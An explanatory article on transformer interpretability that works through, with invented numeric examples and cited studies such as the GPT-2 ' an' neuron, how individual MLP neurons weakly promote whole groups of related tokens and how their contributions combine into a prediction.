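# Neurons that weakly promote a whole group of related words

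## How a neuron raises and lowers the odds of words

A large language model is a program that continues a text by computing a probability for every word that could come next, picking one, and repeating this with the longer text. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are neural networks that process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains thousands of small units called neurons. A neuron outputs a single number, which makes some words more likely to come next and others less likely.

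Interpretability researchers study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, and they would like to be able to look at a neuron and state what it does. This is easy for some neurons, because they make one word much more likely. Others make a whole group of related words, such as the names of drinks, slightly more likely, with no single word standing out. These neurons are harder to label, and researchers still disagree about how much anyone can learn by examining neurons one at a time.

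### Tokens, layers and scores

A model splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A common word like "coffee" is usually one token, while a rare surname may take three or four.

For each token in the text the model keeps a vector, meaning a list of numbers (768 of them in the smallest GPT-2). The vector starts as a fixed entry for that token, and every layer then adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as a sum:

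$$r_i = r_{i-1} + \text{attn}_i + \text{mlp}_i$$

Here $\text{attn}_i$ is the output of the attention block in layer $i$, which moves information between token positions. $\text{mlp}_i$ is the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) layer, which works on each position separately. The neurons are in the MLP layer.

After the last layer, the model compares the residual stream with one fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary. Together these vectors make up the unembedding matrix. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. A dot product is positive when two vectors point roughly the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposing directions. The result is the token's score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $\ell$ into probabilities:

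$$p_t = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_s e^{\ell_s}}$$

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged. Adding 1 to a single token's logit multiplies that token's odds against any other token by $e$, about 2.7.

### What one neuron adds

In a plain MLP layer, each neuron has an input vector $w_{in}$ and an output vector $w_{out}$. The neuron takes the dot product of its input vector with the residual stream $x$ and passes the result through a simple function $f$. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation, $a$. The layer then adds up all its output vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation:

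$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_n a_n \, w_{out,n}, \qquad a_n = f(w_{in,n} \cdot x)$$

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, made this sum the starting point for reading neurons as pushes on words. Training fixes the output vectors, so the text can change only how much of each one the layer adds. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, accordingly describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. (A steering vector is a vector that someone adds to the residual stream to change a model's behavior.)

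We single out the hidden units, rather than the entries of the layer's output vector, because the function $f$ acts on each hidden unit separately. This makes each unit a distinct component, and nothing comparable distinguishes the output entries. The choice made a large difference when Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. The set of components they needed was about 100 times smaller when they used neuron activations instead of entries of the MLP output.

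Most recent models, among them Llama, Gemma and OLMo, use gated MLP layers. A gated neuron has two input vectors instead of one, and its activation is a product:

$$a = \text{Swish}(w_{gate} \cdot x)\,(w_{in} \cdot x)$$

Swish is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and sends large negative ones to nearly zero, with a shallow dip below zero in between. (Gemma uses a close relative of it.) So the gate mostly determines whether the neuron acts, and the other factor, $w_{in} \cdot x$, determines how much and in which direction, since it can be positive or negative. As Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, if the gate value is large and $w_{in} \cdot x$ is strongly negative, the activation is strongly negative and the layer subtracts the output vector instead of adding it.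 The neuron then suppresses the words it promotes when its activation is positive.

Plain neurons can also have negative activations. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, dips slightly below zero, and Geva and colleagues found neurons with negative activations among the ten largest contributors to some GPT-2 layers. But in a gated model, large negative activations are common. The label "positive" is also a convention there, since flipping the signs of both $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ doesn't change the neuron's behavior. Understanding what a gated neuron does requires reading the words at both ends of its list.

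In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) describe a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector lies close to the unembedding vectors of "again" and a few similar tokens. They expected mostly positive activations, based on the neuron's weights. But when they ran the model on about 20 million tokens of text, the gate value was positive and the other factor negative in 67.7% of cases, so the neuron lowered the odds of "again". The strongest of those cases mostly came just before other adverbs, such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The neuron made more sense in the 17.34% of cases where both factors were negative, which made their product positive. The strongest activations there came where "again" was the right next word or a plausible one, for instance on the token "once". A list of the neuron's largest positive and negative activations would have missed these cases, because Swish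 dips only slightly below zero and the activations it produces there are small.

### The contribution to one word's logit

Suppose the final residual stream would be $r$ without a certain neuron. With the neuron, it is $r + a\,w_{out}$. Write $u_t$ for the unembedding vector of token $t$. The logit of $t$ is then

$$u_t \cdot (r + a\,w_{out}) = u_t \cdot r + a\,(w_{out} \cdot u_t)$$

and the last term is what the neuron contributes:

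$$c_t = a\,(w_{out} \cdot u_t)$$

The dot product in the brackets, which Geva and colleagues call a static score, depends only on the model's weights, so it ranks the entire vocabulary for a given neuron regardless of the input text. The activation scales the scores, and a negative activation reverses the ranking. To interpret a neuron, researchers multiply its output vector by the unembedding and list the tokens with the highest scores. When its activation is positive, the neuron promotes these tokens and suppresses those at the bottom of the ranking. The same procedure applied to any internal vector is called the logit lens.

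The neuron multiplies the odds of token $t$ against token $s$ by $e^{c_t - c_s}$. A token's odds therefore rise against every token with a smaller contribution and fall against every token with a larger one, so a token can become less likely even when its own contribution is positive.

### Coffee and drinks

In an invented example, the text so far is "She asked for some more", and the model has narrowed the next word to eight candidates with equal logits: coffee, tea, juice, milk, time, help, paper and money. Each has a probability of 12.5%.

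Neuron A has an activation of 2. Its output vector has a dot product of 1.5 with "coffee" and zero with the other seven words. Its contribution to "coffee" is $2 \times 1.5 = 3$, which multiplies the odds of "coffee" against each of the other words by $e^3$, or about 20.1. The new probability of "coffee" is $20.1 / (20.1 + 7)$, or about 74%.

Neuron B also has an activation of 2, but its output vector has a dot product of 0.4 with each of the four drinks and zero with the rest. Each drink receives a contribution of 0.8, and $e^{0.8}$ is about 2.2. The probability of each drink becomes $2.2 / (4 \times 2.2 + 4)$, or about 17%.

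| | Before | Neuron A, activation 2 | Neuron B, activation 2 | Neuron B, activation −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 12.5% | 74.2% | 17.2% | 7.8% |
| tea, juice, milk (each) | 12.5% | 3.7% | 17.2% | 7.8% |
| time, help, paper, money (each) | 12.5% | 3.7% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| all four drinks together | 50% | 85.2% | 69.0% | 31.0% |

Neuron B raises the total probability of the four drinks from one half to more than two thirds. Each drink rises by less than five percentage points, to 17%, so someone looking only for the word the neuron promotes most would find a four-way tie and might conclude that the neuron hardly matters. Neuron B doesn't change the relative odds among the drinks, so coffee and tea, which were equally likely before, still are. Neuron A raises the total for drinks by more, but only because it promotes coffee, and it makes tea, juice and milk less likely.

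A neuron can also make a word less likely even when its contribution to that word is positive. In the example, if neuron A contributed 3 to "coffee" and 0.8 to "tea", the probability of "tea" would fall from 12.5% to about 8%.

A neuron's output vector can promote several related words at once because it has a separate dot product with the unembedding vector of every token in the vocabulary. Words that appear in similar contexts tend to have unembedding vectors that point partly in the same direction, and an output vector along that shared direction has a positive dot product with all of them. In GPT-2, Geva and colleagues found such a vector whose top tokens include "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and also "burgers", "bar" and "sushi".

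### What the formula leaves out

The derivation so far omits normalization. Before the unembedding, a transformer divides the residual stream vector by a measure of its size, $\sigma$, so the neuron's contribution becomes $a\,(w_{out} \cdot u_t)/\sigma$. $\sigma$ depends on everything in the residual stream, including the neuron's own output, but the usual shortcut is to treat it as a constant.

The shortcut can be inaccurate. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured its error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They compared the shortcut's estimate for each head with the true direct effect, which they calculated by subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and normalizing again. On average, the estimates were off by 49% of the typical effect size. The error was zero in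 a version of GPT-2 Small that they had fine-tuned to work without normalization. The error for MLP neurons may be larger or smaller than for attention heads, but it has the same cause.

A neuron's word list is more reliable than the exact size of its contributions. Geva and colleagues compared the top 30 tokens of each GPT-2 output vector with and without normalizing the vector first. On average, the two lists shared about 23 or 24 tokens, an intersection over union of 64.5%. For random vectors, the overlap was near zero.

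A bigger omission is that the formula covers only the direct path from the neuron to the logits, even though every later layer also reads what the neuron writes. An early neuron that adds a bit of "drink" to the residual stream may activate a later neuron that strongly promotes "coffee", or one that removes the "drink" direction. Gerstner and Schütze looked for signs of both effects by comparing the vectors that neurons detect with the vectors they write. In all 12 models they examined, neurons in the early and middle layers tended to reinforce what they detected, while those in the last layers tended to remove it. The direct contribution is therefore most trustworthy for neurons near the end of the network, where few layers remain to change its effect. For other neurons, the more informative test is ablation, which means switching the neuron off, running the remaining layers and seeing what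 changes in the output.

### Three ways to be weak

A neuron's contribution to a word can be small for different reasons, and that word's probability alone is not enough to tell them apart. If neuron A has an activation of 0.2 instead of 2, its contribution to "coffee" drops to 0.3, and the probability of "coffee" rises from 12.5% to only 16.2%. Keeping the activation at 2 but shrinking the output vector to a tenth of its length has the same effect. Neuron B at full activation similarly raises the probability to 17.2%.

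A neuron that is weakly active on one token may be strongly active on the next. Most activations are low, and a model seems able to do without most of the low ones. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run of the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

A short output vector is a permanent property of the neuron, but a large activation can make up for it. Geva and colleagues therefore measure the size of a neuron's update as the absolute value of its activation times the length of its output vector.

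Neuron B is weak in a different way, which that measure does not detect. A neuron can have a high activation and a long output vector and still promote each word only slightly, because its effect is spread over many words. Neuron B's contributions add up to 3.2, slightly more than neuron A's 3. Detecting this spread requires looking at the distribution of all the dot products, for example by computing its kurtosis. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) uses this statistic to distinguish neurons that act on a few tokens from neurons that act slightly on many.

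### One broad feature or several unrelated ones

The four drink names belong to one semantic field, a group of words related in meaning. So neuron B may stand for a single feature, a property of the text that the model represents and uses. The feature might be "the next word names a drink".

A neuron C with an activation of 2 and a dot product of 0.4 with each of "coffee", "tea", "help" and "paper" would produce the same probabilities as neuron B, 17.2% for each of these four words and 7.8% for each of the other four. But no obvious single feature covers the four promoted words. Neuron C looks polysemantic, meaning that it appears to serve several features, which in the strict sense of the term must be unrelated. Researchers have observed polysemantic neurons, and one of the proposed explanations is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving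 the features overlapping directions.

A neuron with no leading word may represent one broad feature, or it may be polysemantic and represent several unrelated ones. The probabilities alone can't distinguish these cases, but the texts that activate the neuron can help. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) contrasts a neuron that responds to French text with one that responds to six unrelated sequences of words. Although French text includes an enormous range of sentences, a single word describes what they share, while each of the six sequences needs its own description.

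Many neurons fall between these two. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports that, in experiments with image models, smaller networks had neurons for coarser concepts, such as one car neuron covering many kinds of car, where larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars. Few people would call the broad car neuron a mixture. The GPT-2 vector that promotes "coffee", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi" is harder to classify, because it could stand for one feature, roughly "going out to eat or drink", or for a mixture of drinks, food and places. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what one accepts as a single concept, and they prefer to ask what the neuron does in the model's computation.

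The answer can also depend on whether one looks at what activates a neuron or at what it contributes. The French neuron and the neuron with six word sequences differ in what activates them, while neurons B and C differ in what they contribute. The two properties need not go together, since a neuron that fires in several unrelated contexts still adds the same output vector, or its reverse, every time. Past work mostly labeled neurons by what makes them fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that some of the apparent disorder goes away once one also looks at what neurons contribute.

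## GPT-2 Large: a neuron for “ an” and a neuron for “ though” and “ however”

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the first sound of the next word, but a language model has to produce the article before that word. In *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* (2023), Joseph Miller and Clement Neo investigated how GPT-2 does this and found a neuron that strongly promotes the token " an", which includes the space. They then looked for other neurons that promote a single word, but one of their first candidates promoted both " though" and " however".

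### Apples and lemons

Miller and Neo had trouble finding a prompt that GPT-2 would continue with " an", so they gave up on the smallest version and moved to GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters and 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35. The prompt that worked was "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear ...", after which the model gives " an" a probability of 64%. Without the first sentence, it gives higher probability to continuations such as "up". If "apple" is replaced with "lemon", it predicts " a".

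They first applied the logit lens after each layer and subtracted the logit of " a" from the logit of " an". The difference jumped after the MLP of layer 31. To test whether that layer really matters, they used activation patching. This means running the model on the apple prompt and saving its activations, then running it on the lemon prompt with one component's activation replaced by the saved one. If $d$ is the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a", the score for that component is

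$$\text{recovery} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{lemon}}}{d_{\text{apple}} - d_{\text{lemon}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the patch fully restores the preference for " an", and 0 means that it changes nothing. MLP layers 0 and 31 stood out. Layer 0 matters for nearly everything GPT-2 does, so Miller and Neo concentrated on layer 31. They could patch each of its 5,120 neurons separately because neurons in the same layer don't feed into each other. Patching neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of the logit difference. Patching the whole layer recovered 49%, so the other 5,119 neurons together either contributed nothing or very slightly reduced the preference for " an".

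The logit lens had made layer 31 look responsible for almost all of the change, so it isn't obvious why patching that layer restores only half. One suggested explanation is that a later layer, still working from the lemon text, adds to the logit of " a".

Patching detects only differences between the two prompts, so the 50% also leaves out anything the neuron does equally in both. A neuron that promoted " an" equally after "apple" and after "lemon" would score zero. The figure comes from a single pair of prompts, so Miller and Neo then looked at the neuron's weights and its activations on ordinary text.

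### Congruence, and a check on ten million tokens

They call the dot product $w_{out} \cdot u_t$ "congruence"; Geva and colleagues call it the static score. Neuron 892 is far more congruent with " an" than with comparison words such as " any" and " had". The few other tokens that stand out are mostly forms of the same word: " An", "An" and "an". Some other neurons are also fairly congruent with " an", but far less than neuron 892.

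They ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text and recorded, at every position, the neuron's activation and whether " an" was the model's top prediction. They then grouped the positions into activation bins 0.2 wide and calculated how often " an" was the top prediction in each bin. This share rose with the activation, though the curve was somewhat noisy, and above an activation of about 10, " an" was almost always the top prediction. The model made " an" its top prediction only about 1,500 times, although the word occurred about 12,000 times in the text.

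Neuron 892 acts late in the model's computation, and Miller and Neo said they could not fully explain how the model predicts that a vowel is coming. Later studies of other models supply much of the explanation. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, examined three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, using only texts on which the model correctly predicted both the article and the word after it. When the model selected the article, its internal state already contained a prediction of the following word. In the best layers, the right word was among the top five candidates about 90% of the time. They also found a single direction that separates words by their first sound and correctly sorts "hour" and "university" despite their misleading spelling. Changing the internal state along the matching direction flipped 84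 to 90% of article choices in the best layers.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) traced a similar process in the Qwen-3 models. After "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" activate other features that promote " an". When they blocked this indirect route, boosting the "accountant" features had much less effect on the article. Their two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". GPT-2 Large is in the same size range and also tended to choose "a".

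### The neuron that failed the test

Miller and Neo suspected that the " an" curve was noisy because other neurons also promote " an". A token promoted by only one neuron should give a cleaner curve. To find such tokens, they measured how much more congruent each token's most congruent neuron was than the second, and looked at the tokens with the largest gaps. One of these was " though", whose most congruent neuron is neuron 1921 of layer 28.

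The plot for this neuron was much messier than the one for the " an" neuron because, in the texts that activate it most, the next word was sometimes " though" and sometimes " however". Both tokens were also outliers in the neuron's congruence list, which is based on the weights.

The search compared neurons with each other for one token at a time. It could show that no other neuron promoted " though" as well as this one, but it did not check whether this neuron also promoted another word. The plot then counted only the positions where " though" was the top prediction, so the test recorded a failure whenever the neuron was active and " however" was the top prediction.

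Suppose, with invented numbers, that the neuron has a high activation at 100 positions, and that " though" wins at 45 of them, " however" at 40 and some unrelated word at 15. The one-word test gives the neuron 45%, although one of its two words won 85% of the time. At a still higher activation the two might win every time but split 30 to 70, and the score would fall to 30% just as the neuron became more effective. In general, for a neuron that promotes a group $G$ of words, the one-word score at activation $a$ is a product:

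$$P(\text{though wins} \mid a) = P(G \text{ wins} \mid a) \times P(\text{though wins} \mid G \text{ wins}, a)$$

Only the first factor measures how well the neuron's activation predicts its group. If the neuron contributes about equally to both words, as neuron B does to coffee and tea, the rest of the model determines the second factor.

The " an" neuron also promotes several tokens, yet its curve was fairly clean. Miller and Neo's tentative explanation is that " An" and "An" are rare in text, so the model seldom predicts them instead of " an", and that "an" without the space has a clearly lower congruence. If this is right, the one-word test worked for " an" because the other tokens the neuron promotes are uncommon, and it failed for " though" because " however" is common.

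### Searching for one-word neurons

Their remedy was to search for neurons that promote only one token, and they required the match to hold in both directions. The search runs as follows:

1. For each token, find the most congruent neuron.
2. For each neuron, find the most congruent token.
3. Keep the pairs that appear on both lists.
4. Score each pair by multiplying two gaps: the neuron's congruence with its top token minus that with its second token, and the token's congruence with its top neuron minus that with its second neuron.

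They called this "mutually exclusive" congruence. The top-ranked pair was neuron 4142 of layer 33 and the token "i". In each of the top five pairs, the neuron's activation was strongly related to whether the token was the top prediction.

The search removes neurons like the " though" neuron by design. If a neuron has a congruence of 3.0 with one word and 2.9 with another, its first gap is 0.1. A neuron with 3.0 and 1.0 has a gap of 2, so it scores 20 times higher if the second gap is the same. A neuron that promotes a whole topic would score near zero however strongly it acts. The five clean plots therefore show that one-word neurons exist in GPT-2 Large, but not how common they are among its roughly 184,000 neurons.

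The second gap removes words that several neurons promote together. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found that this is common. They studied GPT-2 Medium models trained from five different random starting points and found many neurons in the later layers that promote or suppress a coherent set of tokens. One promotes the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years, and another suppresses tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. Often several neurons act on the same set. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons make partly independent errors, so together they give a better estimate of whether, say, a year comes next. A search for exclusive pairs would discard most of these neurons.

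A follow-up study dropped the exclusivity requirement. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, coined the term "next-token neuron" and scored each neuron by its single highest congruence:

$$s_i = \max_t \; w_{out,i} \cdot u_t$$

The researchers took the 40 highest-scoring neurons in each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large. The " though" neuron is three layers too early to be included. The scoring formula ignores a neuron's second-highest word, so a neuron with two nearly equal words can score as high as a one-word neuron, and its label shows only one of the words. The researchers also acknowledge that they looked only at texts that activate the neurons most strongly, which leaves open what these neurons do at ordinary activations.

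### Spillover between similar words

A neuron that learned to promote " though" can also promote " however" just because the two words have similar unembedding vectors. Suppose both vectors have length 1 and their cosine similarity, which is then equal to their dot product, is 0.6. A neuron that writes exactly in the direction of " though" and adds 3 to its logit will also add $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$ to the logit of " however". This makes the odds of " however" about 6 times higher relative to a word whose logit the neuron doesn't change.

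Like the vectors of the drink names, the two vectors are similar because the words fit into similar texts. A sentence that could continue with " though" could often continue with " however", so the model needs to raise both logits in the same situations, which is easier when their vectors point in similar directions. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, proved that under certain regularity conditions, if a model predicts tokens accurately, the distance between two token vectors closely tracks the difference between the contexts in which the tokens appear. The guarantee weakens for rare tokens. *Probability Signature* (2025) empirically traces the similarity among unembedding vectors to the token statistics of the training data.

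This kind of spillover is the default, but the amount can vary between neurons. The table shows three ways the neuron could act in the invented example. "Length" is the length of the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream (its activation times its output vector).

| Direction of the output vector | Length | Contribution to " though" | Contribution to " however" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly along " though" | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
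| Halfway between the two words | 3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Toward " though", at right angles to " however" | 3.75 | 3 | 0 |

The first neuron promotes related words only because their vectors are similar to that of its top word. The second promotes " however" more than its similarity to " though" can explain, so something in the neuron's own weights must favor " however". The third avoids promoting related words, and its vector needs to be only 25% longer to do so. It is therefore reasonable to check a neuron by calculating how much it would promote the neighbors of its top word through similarity alone, then seeing whether it promotes any of them more than that.

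We don't know the answer for the real " though" neuron. A reader commenting on the study raised the same possibility for the various forms of " an" and proposed computing the cosines between their vectors, but Miller and Neo's write-up doesn't include such a comparison. The answer doesn't affect the model's output, since " however" gains the same amount either way, but it does affect whether we should describe the neuron as promoting " though" with some spillover or as promoting words that mark a contrast. These two descriptions may also be less distinct than the table suggests, because training shapes the neurons and the token vectors together.

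Two things complicate the check in real models. First, all token vectors may have a component in common. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, measured the cosines between token vectors in dozens of models. In most large models the cosines cluster around zero, and related words have the highest ones. But a second group of mostly smaller models has average cosines well above zero, typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Nearly all of these models use the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end, as GPT-2 does. If the average cosine in the example were 0.3, the first neuron would add 0.9 to the logit of a typical unrelated word. Only differences between logits matter, so this 0.9 has to be subtracted from the neuron's contribution to each word, which leaves 2.1 for " though" and only 0.9 for " however".

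The second complication is that token vectors differ in length. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, tokens the model rarely predicts tend to have longer unembedding vectors. In the example, a rare word with a vector of length 2 and the same cosine of 0.6 would receive $3 \times 0.6 \times 2 = 3.6$, more than " though" itself, so it would top the list of a neuron that points exactly at another word. This may help explain why Miller and Neo kept finding the same odd tokens near the top of many neurons' lists, which puzzled them.

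Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, partly control for this by listing a neuron's words twice, once in the usual way and once after removing up to eight of the strongest directions in the unembedding matrix. If a word stays on the list, its place there depends less on what the whole vocabulary shares. But this doesn't remove the specific similarity between " though" and " however".

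He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, get closer to that by breaking up the token vectors themselves. They write each unembedding vector as the average vector plus a limited number of parts from a shared list, plus a remainder:

$$u_t = \mu + \sum_i z_{t,i}\, d_i + r_t$$

Near-synonyms have separate vectors but can share parts $d_i$. The average $\mu$ cancels in any difference between two logits. He et al. applied this decomposition to the model's internal states. On a text about a programmer reporting a crash, the logit for "bug" was 20.37 higher than for "insect", and the largest contributions came from parts related to software defects. Their reconstruction gets the sign right and the size within 50% for roughly 72 to 81% of the logit differences they tested, depending on the model. The same sum works for a neuron's output vector and could show whether the neuron writes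 along a part that " though" and " however" share, or along parts specific to each.

### Dot product or cosine

In the comments on the study, a reader asked why Miller and Neo had used the dot product instead of the cosine. The reader argued that the length of an output vector seems arbitrary, because doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output vector doesn't change what the neuron does. One of the two researchers replied that the dot product enters the logits. If two output vectors point the same way and one is 100 times longer, the longer one has 100 times the effect on " an" at the same activation.

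Both points are right, and the disagreement depends on the activation function. With ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, the rescaling is exact. The reader later pointed out that GPT-2 uses GELU, for which it isn't. If a GELU neuron's input is 1, it adds 0.84 times its output vector. After the rescaling, it would add 0.98 times the original vector. The difference nearly disappears for inputs of 4 or more, so the objection still holds for strongly active neurons. It holds completely in gated models such as Llama, where the activation is proportional to $w_{in} \cdot x$, so doubling $w_{in}$ and halving $w_{out}$ changes nothing. Penalizing large weights during training discourages very uneven splits between the two vectors but doesn't fix their lengths.

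Whether to use the dot product or the cosine depends on the comparison. When ranking words for one neuron, the length of the output vector has no effect because it is the same for every word. Switching to the cosine then only removes the differences in length between token vectors, which keeps rare words from filling the top of the list but no longer gives the actual effect on the logits. When ranking neurons for one word, the token vector is the same, but the lengths of the neurons' output vectors affect the ranking. The dot product can then mislead, because a neuron with a short output vector may have large activations. Miller and Neo's search makes both kinds of comparison. In the exchange, one of them suggested correcting congruence for the size of the input weights. The contribution $a\,(w_{out} \cdot u_t)$ avoids the problem, since any exact rescaling changes $a$ and $w_{out}$ by inverse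 factors, but calculating it requires running the model on text.

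## GPT-2 and WikiLM: neurons that promote a whole topic, and how they add up to one word

Miller and Neo started from single words and looked for neurons that promote them. A year earlier, Geva and colleagues had instead picked neurons at random, listed the words each one promotes most, and asked people what those words had in common. The words often shared a topic or a grammatical class. This raises the question of how a model with such neurons arrives at one particular word.

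### A factor for every token

If token $t$ has probability $p_t$ without a certain neuron, and the neuron contributes $c_t$ to its logit, the new probability is

$$p'_t = \frac{p_t \, e^{c_t}}{\sum_s p_s \, e^{c_s}}$$

So the neuron multiplies every token's probability by that token's own factor, $e^{c_t}$, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1 again.

Geva and colleagues summarize this as the rule that a positive contribution makes a token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The coffee and tea example showed exceptions, but the rule is nearly right for a neuron that promotes a few hundred tokens out of 50,000, as long as those tokens weren't already likely, because the denominator then stays close to 1.

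When several neurons act on the same token, their contributions add up, so their factors multiply. Three neurons that each give a word a factor of 2 together give it a factor of 8.

### What do these 30 words have in common?

Geva and colleagues studied the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, and WikiLM, their name for a 16-layer model by Baevski and Auli that was trained on Wikipedia articles. WikiLM has 4,096 neurons per layer and a vocabulary of 267,744 whole words. The researchers drew ten neurons at random from each layer, 120 from GPT-2 and 160 from WikiLM, and listed the 30 tokens with the highest dot products for each neuron's output vector.

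Graduate students in natural language processing then looked for patterns in each list. A pattern counted only if at least four of the 30 tokens fit it. The students described each pattern and classified it as semantic (such as mammals) or syntactic (such as past-tense verbs). For WikiLM they could also choose "names", because names make up much of its vocabulary. Each list took them an average of 8.5 minutes.

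For comparison, the students annotated lists from ten random vectors, with entries drawn from a normal distribution that matched the mean and spread of the real vectors' entries. A third set of lists came from the outputs of whole MLP layers, each a sum over thousands of neurons.

| Share of top-30 tokens that fit a pattern | GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Output vectors of single neurons | 37% | 55.1% |
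| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Outputs of whole layers | 46% | 39.4% |
| Outputs of whole layers, without patterns of stopwords or punctuation | 11.8% | 19.7% |

In GPT-2, about 11 of a neuron's 30 top tokens fit some pattern, compared with about 5 for a random vector. The difference was larger for patterns of meaning, which covered 24.9% of the tokens for real GPT-2 vectors and 4% for random ones. In WikiLM, the random vectors produced no patterns of meaning or syntax, so all of their matches were names.

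A large part of the whole-layer figures comes from very common words and punctuation marks. Leaving these out barely changes the result for single neurons, which stays at 36.7% in GPT-2 and 55.1% in WikiLM. Adding up a whole layer hides most of the patterns, which is the main reason to read neurons one at a time.

The lists had an average of 1.1 patterns in GPT-2 and 1.5 in WikiLM, compared with roughly 0.5 for random vectors. One GPT-2 neuron promotes "kg", "percent", "yards", "pounds" and "hours", and another promotes "which", "whose", "who" and "wherein". A WikiLM neuron promotes words for groups of people, such as "policymakers", "geneticists" and "Ohioans".

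The four-token rule favors low counts, so they are weak evidence that most neurons have one meaning. For example, one GPT-2 neuron's top tokens include four words for drinks as well as "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". An annotator who thinks of "food and drink" finds one pattern with seven words. Another might mark only the four drinks, since the other three words are too few for a pattern. Both count one pattern, so we can't tell from the count whether the neuron has one broad topic or a narrow one plus something else.

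### What the lists leave out

A list of a neuron's top 30 tokens covers about 0.06% of GPT-2's vocabulary. The neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found for the numbers from 1700 to 2050 promotes more than ten times that many tokens. The list would also miss a second topic whose words begin at rank 31, and the bottom of the ranking, which contains the words that a GPT-2 neuron promotes when its activation is negative.

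The students also worked from lists of words without scores. A list headed by "coffee" looks the same whether the neuron promotes coffee ten times as strongly as tea or both equally. The study therefore shows that many neurons promote related words, but not how evenly. Neurons like neuron B in the drinks example, which promotes no word above the others, could be common or rare among them.

Annotators can also miss patterns. Many tokens are pieces of words, uncommon words or words with several meanings, and some patterns, such as the names of European villages near rivers, take special knowledge to recognize. For WikiLM, the researchers added short descriptions from a dictionary or Wikipedia, which did not always help. In their published example, an annotator assigned 24 of the 30 words, including "front", "rear", "upstream" and "north", to positions and directions, but left out "hind", which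 had a description of a fish next to it.

Geva and colleagues conclude that their figures underestimate how often neurons promote a recognizable group. This is plausible, but coincidental patterns probably also raise the figures, since people found patterns even in lists from random vectors. In GPT-2, 63% of the top tokens fit no pattern. They could be noise, part of a pattern that nobody noticed, or traces of another feature.

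### Turning on "safe" and "thanks"

A list of related words doesn't prove that the neuron makes those words more likely in the output, so Geva and colleagues also changed some activations directly. In a 24-layer GPT-2, they hand-picked ten neurons whose lists contained words such as "safe", "peaceful" and "thanks", and fixed each neuron's activation at 3, a fairly high value. They then had the model continue 1,225 prompts that tend to lead to toxic text.

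An automatic classifier rated 58.5% of the unmodified model's continuations as toxic. With the ten neurons turned on, the share fell to 30.8%. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, also rose somewhat, from 21.7 to 25.3.

When the researchers instead drew ten neurons at random from all those with harmless word lists, 52.7% of the continuations were still toxic. The effect therefore seems to come from the topic of the lists and not just from disturbing the model. This is evidence that promoting a whole group of related words can steer a model, but it doesn't show what these ten neurons do at their usual activations.

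### Two topics and one word

In an invented example, a model has five candidates for the next word: Rome, pasta, Vespa, Paris and Madrid. All have the same logit, so each has a probability of 20%. One neuron adds 2 to the logits of the three Italian items. Another adds 2 to the logits of the three capitals.

| | Neither neuron | Italian neuron only | Capital neuron only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
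| Rome | 20% | 30.6% | 30.6% | 64.9% |
| pasta, Vespa (each) | 20% | 30.6% | 4.1% | 8.8% |
| Paris, Madrid (each) | 20% | 4.1% | 30.6% | 8.8% |

With the Italian neuron alone, Rome is at about 31%, tied with pasta and Vespa. Adding the capital neuron breaks the tie because Rome is the only word that both neurons promote. Rome's logit is now 4 and the others are at 2, so it is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as each of them. Someone who studied only one of the neurons would find a three-way tie rather than the answer "Rome".

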